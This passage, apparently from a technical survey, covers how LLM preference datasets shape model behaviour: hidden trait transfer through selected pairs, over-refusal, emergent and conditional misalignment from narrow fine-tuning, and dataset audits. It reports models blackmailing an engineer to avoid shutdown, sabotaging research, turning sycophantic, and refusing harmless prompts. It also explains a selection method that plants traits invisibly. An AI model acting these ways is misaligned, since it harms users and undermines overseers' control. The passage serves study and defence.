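As a simplified example, suppose every pair is a vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction in 10,000 dimensions. Its correlation with any given trait is then typically about 0.01, far too weak for a reader to notice. The tenth of the pairs with the highest correlations average about 0.018. In the sum of 25,000 of these pairs, the parts that point towards the trait add up to about 440, while the other parts point in all directions and mostly cancel, leaving about 160. The sum therefore has a correlation of 0.94 with the trait, compared with around 0.01 for 25,000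 pairs picked at random.

Unlike random pairs, many real pairs share directions such as "longer" or "more helpful", which don't cancel out. Aden-Ali and colleagues similarly argue that the examples in an SFT dataset tend to point towards whatever the dataset is meant to teach, which leaves less variety to select from. The differences between chosen and rejected responses are more varied, so the method should work better on preference data.

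### Selecting pairs for a trait they don't mention

Aden-Ali and colleagues turned this account into a method called logit-linear selection. It leaves the text and the labels of an existing preference dataset alone and only decides which pairs to keep. A selector model scores each pair:

$$w = \big[\log \pi(y_c \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

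The score measures how much the system prompt increases the selector's preference for the chosen response. If the chosen response leads by 2.0 in log-probability without the system prompt and by 2.3 with it, the pair scores 0.3. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains another model on them with DPO, without any system prompt.

Shetty (2026) describes the experiments in a lecture, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. The team scored Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and kept the highest-scoring tenth of the pairs. They removed anything directly related to the trait. If the trait was a love of some animal, they removed every pair that mentioned it, and if it was a habit of answering in a foreign language, they removed every pair that wasn't in English.

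The trained models still acquired the traits. When asked for budgeting advice, one compared large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes. Another, trained on pairs selected using a system prompt about an evil ruler, recommended punishing dissent harshly when asked how it would run a kingdom. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* also reports that the same selected pairs affect models whose architectures differ from the selector's.

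Transfer between architectures needs an extra assumption. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of notes on Shetty's lecture, states that $\psi$ must be roughly the same in different models and must change little during fine-tuning. If so, a pair that points towards a trait for the selector also does so for the student. The same assumption would be needed to explain how Qwen's responses changed Olmo. By contrast, subliminal learning through number sequences works best when both models have the same origin.

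Feng and colleagues reproduced the selection effect and found that it depends heavily on training settings. It was stronger when they trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, than when they updated the whole model. It disappeared when $\beta$ was small, which is surprising because a larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the reference model. Feng and colleagues suspect that restricting training in these ways favours simple solutions, and that "behave as if you had this system prompt" is a simple way to fit the data. They reported the learning rate that produced the strongest trait in each setting, so their results are better evidence of how strong the effect can be than of its usual strength.

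Selection also worked on synthetic pairs in which a model wrote the chosen response under the biasing system prompt and the rejected one under an ordinary prompt. The highest-scoring pairs passed on the trait more strongly than a random set of the same size. Pairs made with different instructions for the two sides can evidently carry traces of those instructions, some more than others.

Labels alone can also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote all the responses and a biased judge only picked between them, yet training on those choices sometimes passed on the judge's preference. The effects were uneven, and weaker when the judge compared responses in the ordinary way, by giving a verdict in text.

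### Why selection barely worked on the Olmo pairs

Blank and colleagues also used logit-linear selection to look for pairs that cause sycophancy. They needed a system prompt that makes a model give up correct answers, and tested 12 candidates. The best one told the model to yield to social pressure and to change its answer when someone disputes it. On a separate set of questions, it raised the rate at which the SFT model gave up correct answers from 22.6% to 38.6%. A prompt that called the model "extremely sycophantic" and told it to always agree raised the rate by only 0.8 points, so general flattery and agreement are not the same trait as giving up correct answers.

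They scored the delta-learning pairs with the best prompt, then trained models on the top 25,000 pairs and control models on 25,000 random pairs. Under the settings that Aden-Ali and colleagues had used, the selected pairs raised sycophancy by less than three points more than the random pairs did, across 12 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate. Under Olmo 3's own settings, there was no difference. Deleting the top 25,000 pairs from the data didn't reduce sycophancy either. The same method worked on Tulu 2.5, where the selected pairs made the model clearly more sycophantic than random pairs did.

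Blank and colleagues attribute this to how the datasets were built. In Tulu 2.5, some pairs point towards sycophancy and others away from it, so their effects roughly cancel out in a random sample and selection makes a large difference. The delta-learning pairs all come from the same two models. If nearly every pair leans slightly towards sycophancy, a random sample already has the full effect and selection can add little.

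This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Even if all the pairs lean the same way, some should lean more than others, and a good score should be higher for those pairs. Either the pairs hardly differ in how much they lean, or the score doesn't measure what made Olmo more sycophantic. The system prompt tells a model to give in to pressure, while the difference between a large Qwen model and a small one may involve something broader that shows up as giving in only when a user objects. A more direct test would check whether the delta-learning pairs have a clearly positive average score, and whether that average predicts the results for other pairs of generators. Until someone runs this test, weak correlations are a good but unconfirmed candidate for the cause of Olmo's sycophancy.

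Differences in training settings complicate the comparison. In the recipe from Aden-Ali and colleagues, the student trains on only the first 20 tokens of each response and goes through the data eight times. Under Olmo 3's settings, it trains on whole responses and goes through the data once. Both models trained with Olmo 3's settings, including the one trained on random pairs, were more sycophantic than any of the models trained on delta-learning pairs with the other recipe. Much of the signal may therefore come after the first 20 tokens.

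### Recovering a description of the trait

If no single pair reveals the trait, a developer could look for a description that fits the whole dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) does this with SALVE (search-aided latent verbalization), which searches for a system prompt that lowers the training loss without changing the model's weights. The method relies on a proof that, if a model wrote the data under some system prompt, no other system prompt fits the data better in the long run.

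Trying out every possible text is hopeless, so SALVE works in three steps:

1. It places a list of adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, where the system prompt would go, and trains those vectors to lower the loss on the dataset.
2. It asks the model to state its system prompt, which turns the vectors into readable text.
3. It builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round, the model proposes 16 continuations for each of the four best drafts so far, and SALVE keeps the four that give the lowest loss on 256 training examples.

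Hu and colleagues first tested the method on number sequences from models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. With the recovered prompts as system prompts, the model named the target animal as its favourite 88% of the time. An older method that also puts a soft prompt into words succeeded in 17 of 20 runs. Seven other ways of searching for a prompt never named the animal, and several produced gibberish that still lowered the loss.

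SALVE also recovered the animal from number sequences that had hardly changed the behaviour of the models trained on them. When Hu and colleagues changed the usual training, for example by adding 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, the trait appeared in models that had shown almost no sign of it. A dataset that seems harmless after one training run might therefore be harmful when the training method changes.

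For preference data, SALVE uses the DPO loss. Hu and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to select 25,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5 for sycophancy and another 25,000 for misalignment, meaning a wish to harm people. They then ran SALVE with five models, four of them unrelated to the selector. A separate model read each recovered prompt and predicted how training on the data would change behaviour, and another checked the predictions. For almost every model used to run SALVE, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which the trait could usually be predicted. On random pairs, the predictions almost never matched the trait.

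The recovered prompts are sometimes hard to use. One from the sycophancy data contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about carbs. Another, from the misalignment data, switched into Chinese partway through. A developer who doesn't know the trait in advance would have to decide which parts of a prompt to take seriously and which of several runs to trust.

Hu and colleagues also tested only datasets built to carry a trait. In Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs, the chosen and rejected responses presumably differ most in quality, so SALVE might return a description of a capable, thorough assistant and miss the sycophancy. They name such naturally occurring effects as a next step. Their sycophancy data came from the "extremely sycophantic" prompt, which barely made Olmo abandon its answers, so success on that data doesn't show that SALVE would find the habit Blank and colleagues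 measured.

The evidence from real training pipelines is even narrower. Blank and colleagues studied students with 7 or 8 billion parameters from two open families, Olmo and Tülu, because few developers release both preference data and the checkpoints from each stage of training. They measured one form of sycophancy, on easy multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer with a single letter. It is unknown whether larger students pick up as much from their generators, or whether the same pairs make a model give in during longer conversations, where it can explain why it was right.

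## Narrow coverage and how far the lesson spreads

DPO made Olmo 3 more likely to give in when a user objects, although few of the preference pairs used in training include a second message from the user. A lesson can therefore spread well beyond the data. Developers also run into the opposite problem, where a model behaves well on prompts like those in its training data and badly on others. Both problems depend partly on coverage, which is the range of subjects, conversation forms and situations in a dataset.

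Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to admit its mistakes. The table shows five ways the pairs could be too narrow.

| Dimension | A narrow dataset | What the pairs leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Only mistakes in arithmetic | Whether to admit a bug or a wrong date |
| Length and turns | Only short, two-turn conversations | Whether to admit a mistake from 20 turns earlier |
| Language | Only English | Whether to do the same in Turkish |
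| User intent | Only users who sincerely want to check an answer | What to do when a user just wants the model to agree |
| Cases where the behaviour should not appear | The model was wrong every time | Whether to stand by a correct answer |

The gap in the last row is probably the most dangerous, because a model that apologises whenever anyone objects would fit the data perfectly.

### Refusing harmful requests or refusing everything

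In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, every prompt asks for help with violence and contains a violent word, every chosen response refuses, and every rejected response complies. At least three rules fit all the pairs equally well, but they differ on prompts that the dataset doesn't contain.

| Rule | "How do I kill my neighbour?" | "How do I bake bread?" | "How do I kill a Python process?" |
|---|---|---|---|
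| Refuse everything | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refuse prompts with violent words | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| Refuse harmful requests | Refuse | Answer | Answer |

In the log-linear model of DPO, suppose one feature is 1 whenever a response refuses, and another is 1 only when it refuses a harmful request. If the training data contains only harmful requests, with refusals chosen over compliant answers, both features are 1 in every chosen response and 0 in every rejected one, so they get the same gradient at every step. If the margin reaches 4, each feature contributes 2. The general refusal feature also adds 2 in favour of refusing harmless requests, such as a request to explain how to bake bread.

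Adding 1,000 harmless prompts for which the chosen response answers and the rejected one refuses lowers the average difference in plain refusal from 1 to 0, but lowers the average difference in refusing harmful requests only to 0.5. If both kinds of pair reach a margin of 4, the weight on plain refusal is −4 and the weight on refusing harmful requests is 8.

With bread recipes in the training data, a model can't fit the data by refusing everything, but it can still do so by refusing any prompt that contains violent words. To rule that out, the developer needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The developer also needs harmful prompts that sound innocent, since a model that relies on violent words would answer those.

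Models usually fail by over-refusing, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes as rejecting harmless prompts that superficially resemble toxic ones. They rarely refuse everything, because the rest of their training includes plenty of ordinary questions. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) gives an early demonstration of over-refusal with SFT. With more safety examples in the training data, the models complied with unsafe instructions less often, but they also tended to refuse the harmless questions in XSTest, which are written to resemble unsafe ones.

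The wording of the refusals matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful requests. The table shows how often the model then answered the harmless XSTest questions and complied with harmful requests from two other tests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests complied with |
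|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason, with the stock refusal at the end | 60% | 2%, 4% |
| Reason alone | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason alone, naming the requested action | 80% | 4%, 5% |

A stock refusal like "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" is the same for every harmful prompt, so a model can learn when to produce it from superficial cues, whereas an explanation of why counterfeiting money is illegal only fits a request about counterfeiting. For Mistral-7B, the same change from the first row to the last raised the share of harmless questions answered from 49% to 83%, but compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 1% to 6% on one test and from 0% to 8% on the other.

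Kim and Kim didn't test preference pairs. But if every chosen response opens with the same apology, DPO can widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses just by making that apology more likely. It can do the same by making a telltale preface in the rejected responses less likely.

The more direct remedy is to add look-alikes. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 16,000 of them in 44 categories. One model wrote prompts meant to sound dangerous but be harmless, another judged whether they were unsafe, and several more responded to them. The team kept a prompt only if at least one of the responding models refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. SFT on about 15,000 of these prompts, paired with helpful answers, substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without making the trained models less safe overall.

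Zhang and colleagues also tested 29 models from early 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of the test prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.5%. These figures don't measure how often people met refusals in ordinary use, because the team chose prompts that models refuse.

A model trained only on harmless prompts that look harmful could learn to answer everything, including harmful prompts, because doing so fits that data perfectly. A preference dataset therefore needs both kinds of prompts, with refusals chosen for the harmful ones and rejected for the harmless ones.

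### When the lesson stays too close to the examples

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models acted as autonomous agents in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behavior mainly to a gap in training coverage. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tool use.

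Their first remedy was to train on cases like the test. They used SFT, without preference pairs, on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model had a similar opportunity to misbehave and didn't take it. Averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then had the model write new responses under an extra instruction, for instance to oppose deception and work openly within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

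The improvement didn't carry over to separate automated audits, which look for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on those scenarios.

A dataset of users asking for advice about ethical dilemmas worked better, even though it looked much less like the test. The model only gives advice in these conversations and never has to act. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to do more without human approval. Three million tokens of such conversations reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did. The resulting model also did best on the wider audit.

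The unusual prompts can't be the whole explanation. As a last step, a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The test-like responses weren't rewritten this way, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of better answers.

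Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

More varied reinforcement learning also helped. The team kept the users' requests the same but added longer system prompts and tool descriptions, which the model never needed. The model's behaviour on the agent tests then improved slightly faster than it did with plain chats.

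### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

The insecure-code dataset that Betley and colleagues introduced in 2025 had the opposite effect. It contains 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with a flawed response. After SFT on it, models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it didn't appear after training on secure code.

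Narrow training on subjects other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. SFT on the incorrect answers in any of these subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while SFT on the correct ones didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

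None of these experiments used preference pairs, but Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded incorrect answers from the reasoning model o3-mini. The model became misaligned in several subjects even though it was trained only on scores and had no bad answers to imitate. This result makes it more plausible that preference labels could have a similar effect.

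Reported rates of misaligned answers vary widely. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after SFT on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. The two papers used different questions and scoring rules as well as different models, so the figures don't show that larger models resist the effect.

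Mixing in good data can hide the problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) combined insecure code with harmless chats in various proportions and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures with SFT. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and answer as a Python string, which resembled the code data.

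| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% made little difference for GPT-4o. A similar experiment used recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

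Dubiński and colleagues also retested the seemingly harmless version of the data, in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on this version was misaligned when the test prompt also mentioned an educational purpose.

Repairing a model can also look easier than it is. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 10,000 harmless chats after the insecure code, the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a handful of good examples seemed to repair a model almost instantly, but that differences in response length explained most of the effect. After the lengths were evened out, the model could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

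### Whether the model adopts a bad character

One explanation is that narrow training makes a model act like a generally bad character. Wang and colleagues looked for such a character in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the trained models. SFT on bad advice caused about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it does more than weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

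*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* disputes this explanation. Its experiments used SFT on six open models and measured each test prompt's distance from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activations. The trained models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that average, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed no consistent pattern of this kind when a system prompt instructed them to be evil.

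The correlation overstates how predictable individual answers are. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best-performing layer of each model.

Different datasets also changed the models in different ways. In Olmo, the internal changes caused by bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Cancelling the medical model's own change reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but cancelling the change found in the code model raised them to 15.3%.

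This is good evidence against a single direction of misalignment that every dataset produces. A model could still have several bad characters, or one that appears mainly on prompts like the training data, which would also fit the results of Dubiński and colleagues.

### Character training with preference pairs

The clearest evidence from preference pairs comes from character training, which gives a model a consistent personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to take on 11 characters, including humorous, sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. They described each character in about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".

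The first stage used DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen responses while playing the character, and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones without special instructions. The second stage used SFT on 12,000 texts that the trained model had written in character, including descriptions of itself and ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself.

To see how far the training spread, Maiya and colleagues offered each model two randomly chosen traits from a list of about 150 and had a judge identify which one it adopted. After training, the models favoured the intended traits more often and opposing traits less often, although the character descriptions covered only desired behaviour. Training on the loving character also made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. Part of this increase may have arisen because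 GLM 4.5 Air wrote the chosen responses for all three models and also served as the judge.

The trained characters carried over to a second turn less reliably after DPO alone than after both DPO and SFT. Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question out of character, then had the trained model respond to "Tell me more". A classifier tried to identify the character from the second reply. Its F1 score was between 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone and between 0.86 and 0.95 after both stages. The ten-turn conversations in the SFT data may have helped, but nobody tested them separately from the rest of that data. The test prompts were in English, so the result doesn't show whether the characters carry over to other languages.

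Moving from chat to agent tasks caused a larger drop. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* used the same models and classifier, but had the models send emails as part of a longer task with tools. The F1 score fell from 0.86–0.94 in chat to 0.29–0.55 in the emails. After DPO alone, the email score was 0.18–0.26, not far above the 0.09 expected from guessing. The classifier was trained on chat responses, so it might be worse at classifying emails. But a follow-up in which the models drafted an email without the tools suggested that most of the drop came from the agent task.

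Training a model to take on a character can also give it unintended traits. *Side Effects of Character Training* had language models compare the responses of all 11 Qwen models from Maiya and colleagues, judging them against each character's description in turn. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original model on misalignment, while the model trained to be misaligned scored 115 points above it. Telling the original model to be sarcastic didn't have this effect. In checkpoints from the loving model's training, DPO made the model more loving but lowered its score for goodness.

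Some of the judge models had been trained on the characters, and the authors doubt that misaligned models judge reliably, so the difference between 140 and 115 is weak evidence. Still, a developer who had tested the sarcastic model only for sarcasm would have missed the side effect.

The effects of preference training on one subject can also carry over to others. For example, training on Lee and colleagues' mathematics pairs improved a model's performance in science and programming.

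### General behaviour from coding problems

A narrow dataset can also bring out behaviour unrelated to its subject. In 2026, Rosser and Lee used SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint that hadn't yet had any. They measured seven behaviours, such as presenting both sides of an argument, giving politically liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. They then trained the same starting checkpoint on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone.

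Most of the behaviours appeared anyway. Bold text and validating feelings were less common than after training on the full mixture, and refusals of harmful requests didn't increase. When Rosser and Lee combined the coding data with the examples most closely linked to refusal, refusals returned.

They suggest that the starting model had already learned to behave like an assistant during the last part of pretraining, which included chat data, and that SFT on almost any subject brings this out. Narrow training reproduced the behaviours less well on a checkpoint from before that stage, which fits this explanation.

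Some of the change comes from the model answering more often. The starting model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after SFT on the mixture, and a model has to answer before it can present both sides. Rosser and Lee also trained on only about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full dataset. Even so, their results suggest that leaving a subject out of a dataset doesn't prevent a model's behavior on that subject from changing, and that developers need to cover refusal explicitly.

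### What predicts where a lesson spreads

Most of the evidence on prediction comes from SFT on harmful data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the subject of a prompt from the task the model is asked to do. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained each model on harmful responses from one combination, and tested it on all 12.

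Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring would tend to misbehave more in financial tutoring than in medical summaries. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. The same pattern appeared in a small model trained on artificial data, where the researchers could set exactly how similar the subjects and tasks were.

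The form of the data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewriting bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the original model's internal activity on a prompt could predict how well aligned its answer would be after narrow training. A developer could therefore estimate before training which prompts are at risk of misaligned answers.

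Some prompts make it easier to give a harmful response. A question about a risky investment, for example, allows one more easily than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a judge rate how easily each prompt allowed a coherent but misaligned response, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misalignment. These differences between prompts may explain part of the apparent effect of task, although they can't explain why the task used in training matters. In the artificial data, misalignment also spread further from tasks the model had learned well, but that result is based on only six tasks.

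It's harder to predict whether a good lesson will spread. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any subject and task repaired a misaligned model on their broad test. The repair depended much less on matching the task than the damage did. But these models had been well aligned before the harmful training, and the test didn't include the kind of cues that exposed hidden misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' work. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, were trying to correct behaviour that Claude's original training had left in place, and they found that examples of good behaviour hardly helped unless they explained the reasons for it.

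### Choosing prompts to widen coverage

Asking a model for thousands of prompts at once tends to produce many versions of the same few. Kutasov and colleagues get more variety by working in layers. For their documents, a model first lists about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then divides these into several thousand subtypes and writes several documents for each. For the advice conversations, it starts from principles in the constitution and works towards individual scenarios.

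A model then revises the prompts to remove habits that real users don't have, such as introducing themselves by name or giving long, well-organised background. It also varies system prompts that all begin with "You are". Leaving the advice prompts unrevised raised misbehaviour only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Realistic prompts therefore mattered much less in that test than carefully rewritten answers.

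Maiya and colleagues began with a few handwritten prompts for each statement about a character and had Llama 3.3 70B write more like them. They combined these with a general set of prompts. With the targeted prompts, DPO needed far fewer examples, and the general prompts trained the model to stay in character on unrelated subjects.

A developer can plan coverage as a grid. Five subjects, four tasks, two languages and a choice between one turn and several give 80 combinations. Covering both cases where the behaviour should appear and cases where it shouldn't doubles that to 160 cells, so 8,000 pairs would put 50 in each. If the developer can make only a smaller set, the results of Askin and colleagues suggest cutting subjects before tasks, though nobody has tested this with preference pairs. The cases where the behaviour shouldn't appear need to cover the whole grid. For example, if the behaviour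 is refusal and all the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are about computing, a model can learn to answer questions about killing processes and still refuse to explain how to kill weeds.

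## Checking a dataset before training

A developer can fill in a coverage grid and run many other checks on the dataset before spending anything on training. The table lists the main checks, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read a random sample with the labels hidden | Absurd rejected answers, obvious prefaces, labels that look wrong | Rare faults and differences too slight to notice |
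| Search for leaked words and fields | Scores, quality tags, words copied from the generator's instructions | Giveaways with no fixed wording |
| Look for duplicates and benchmark questions | Repeated prompts, identical pairs with opposite labels, copied test questions | Paraphrases and translations |
| Compare length and formatting | Long answers, bold text or emojis on one side | Features nobody thought to count |
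| Count pairs by domain | Missing subjects, and habits that differ between subjects | Gaps within a domain |
| Relabel with people or several reward models | Wrong labels, and pairs with no clear winner | Mistakes that the labellers share |

Hiding the labels matters because someone who already knows which response is chosen tends to find a reason for it. The reader should pick the better response, write down why, and only then look at the label. The reasons are often more useful than the rate of agreement with the labels. For example, if a reader keeps writing "the other answer was nonsense", the pairs are probably too easy to teach a model much.

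A small sample often misses rare faults. If 1% of pairs have a fault, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% have it, the chance is under 10%, and the developer would have to read about 3,000 pairs to raise it to 95%. A fault that rare would still affect 260 pairs in a dataset the size of Olmo 3's.

A program can search every pair and, for each word or short phrase, count the pairs where only the chosen response contains it and those where only the rejected response does. "Here is a less honest answer" would stand out. But some phrases will look one-sided by chance. If 10,000 phrases each appear in only one of the two responses in just ten pairs, about 20 of them will be on the same side all ten times by luck. To check for this, the developer can search half the data and see which one-sided phrases are still one-sided in the other half.

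This count can't detect a leak in the prompt, because both responses have the same prompt. To find one, the developer has to check the prompt for scores or tags that single out the option the chosen response picks. Finding such a tag doesn't show that a trained model relies on it. Jia and Wu tested for that by moving the tag to a wrong option.

Duplicates give some prompts more weight than the developer intended, and identical pairs with opposite labels partly cancel out. Test questions in the training data can raise benchmark scores without making the model more capable, so one version of a dataset may look better than another only because it contains more of the test. Searching the dataset for long runs of words from the test finds copied questions but not reworded ones.

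To check length, a developer needs both the typical difference between chosen and rejected responses and the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. In the data Curci and colleagues made with Qwen3-4B responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B responses as rejected, the median difference was 510 characters, compared with 64 in the original judged data. They discarded every response that hit the 2,048-token limit so that unfinished text couldn't indicate which response was chosen. Equal average lengths don't rule out the correlation leakage that Moya and colleagues describe.

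The developer should repeat all these counts within each domain, because opposite habits in two subjects can cancel out in the overall figures.

### Training a classifier that never sees the prompt

Checking features one at a time misses combinations of weak clues. A response-only classifier looks at many features together and measures how well they predict the label. A simple version has five steps:

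1. Put the two responses of each pair in random order and remove the prompt.
2. Measure features of each response, such as its length and its numbers of bullet points, bold phrases and exclamation marks. Subtract the second response's values from the first's.
3. Divide the prompts into five groups, and put every pair made from a prompt into that prompt's group.
4. Train a logistic regression on four groups to predict whether the first response is the chosen one, and test it on the fifth. Repeat until each group has been the test group once.
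5. Compare the average accuracy with 50%. Then look at which features have the largest weights and read the pairs about which the classifier is most confident.

The random order prevents the classifier from learning that the first response is always chosen. Keeping all pairs from a prompt in the same group, either training or test, prevents a classifier that uses words from memorising a response's label in training and reusing it in the test. This can otherwise happen in a dataset like UltraFeedback, where one prompt can produce several pairs and the same response can appear in more than one of them.

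Some versions classify single responses instead of pairs, including the one Curci and colleagues used on 11 formatting features. This can understate how well a feature separates chosen from rejected responses within pairs. Suppose chat answers have 100 words when chosen and 90 when rejected, and coding answers have 500 when chosen and 490 when rejected. The chosen response is longer in every pair, so comparing lengths within pairs identifies it 100% of the time. On single responses, length has an AUROC of only 75%, because chosen chat answers are shorter than rejected coding answers.

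The classifier can also use the words themselves, which lets it find phrases nobody thought to list. But it then picks up more of the real differences in quality too, so a high score is harder to interpret.

### An audit of 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs, each from a different prompt. The chosen response is longer in 820 pairs and shorter in the other 180, so a rule that always picks the longer response is right 82% of the time. A classifier that also uses formatting is right 86% of the time. These scores alone don't establish that length is the problem or that formatting hardly matters.

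To check, the developer matches each of the 180 pairs whose rejected response is longer with a pair whose chosen response is longer by about the same amount, and sets aside the remaining 640 pairs. On the 360 matched pairs, the length rule scores 50%. After retraining on these pairs, the classifier still scores 71%.

Formatting therefore matters much more than the original four-point difference suggested. Long answers tend to have more headings, so length already provided most of the information in the headings. In the matched pairs, bold headings appear in 55% of chosen responses and 15% of rejected ones, so the single-feature formula gives an accuracy of 70%. The developer strips the bold markup from both sides and retrains the classifier. It now scores 54%, which is within the 45% to 55% range that guessing would produce about 95% of the time with 360 pairs.

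Training on only the 360 matched pairs would waste nearly two thirds of the data. The developer could instead use them to find the clues and then repair the full dataset, for example by sampling more candidates until some of the good answers are short.

The 82% doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Suppose the developer reads 100 of the pairs with a longer chosen response and finds that in 60 of them the extra text contains a step the user needed. Length is then partly a sign of completeness, and strict length matching would discard many of the pairs that teach the model to be complete. The classifier can show that chosen and rejected responses differ, but a person still has to decide whether the difference is the intended one.

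The right score also depends on the behaviour being taught. To refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, a model has to use the prompt. If refusals are chosen in half the pairs and rejected in the other half, a classifier that only detects refusals should score 50%, and a much higher score suggests that the dataset lacks one kind of prompt. Accuracy and clarity, however, should make chosen responses recognisable whatever the prompt.

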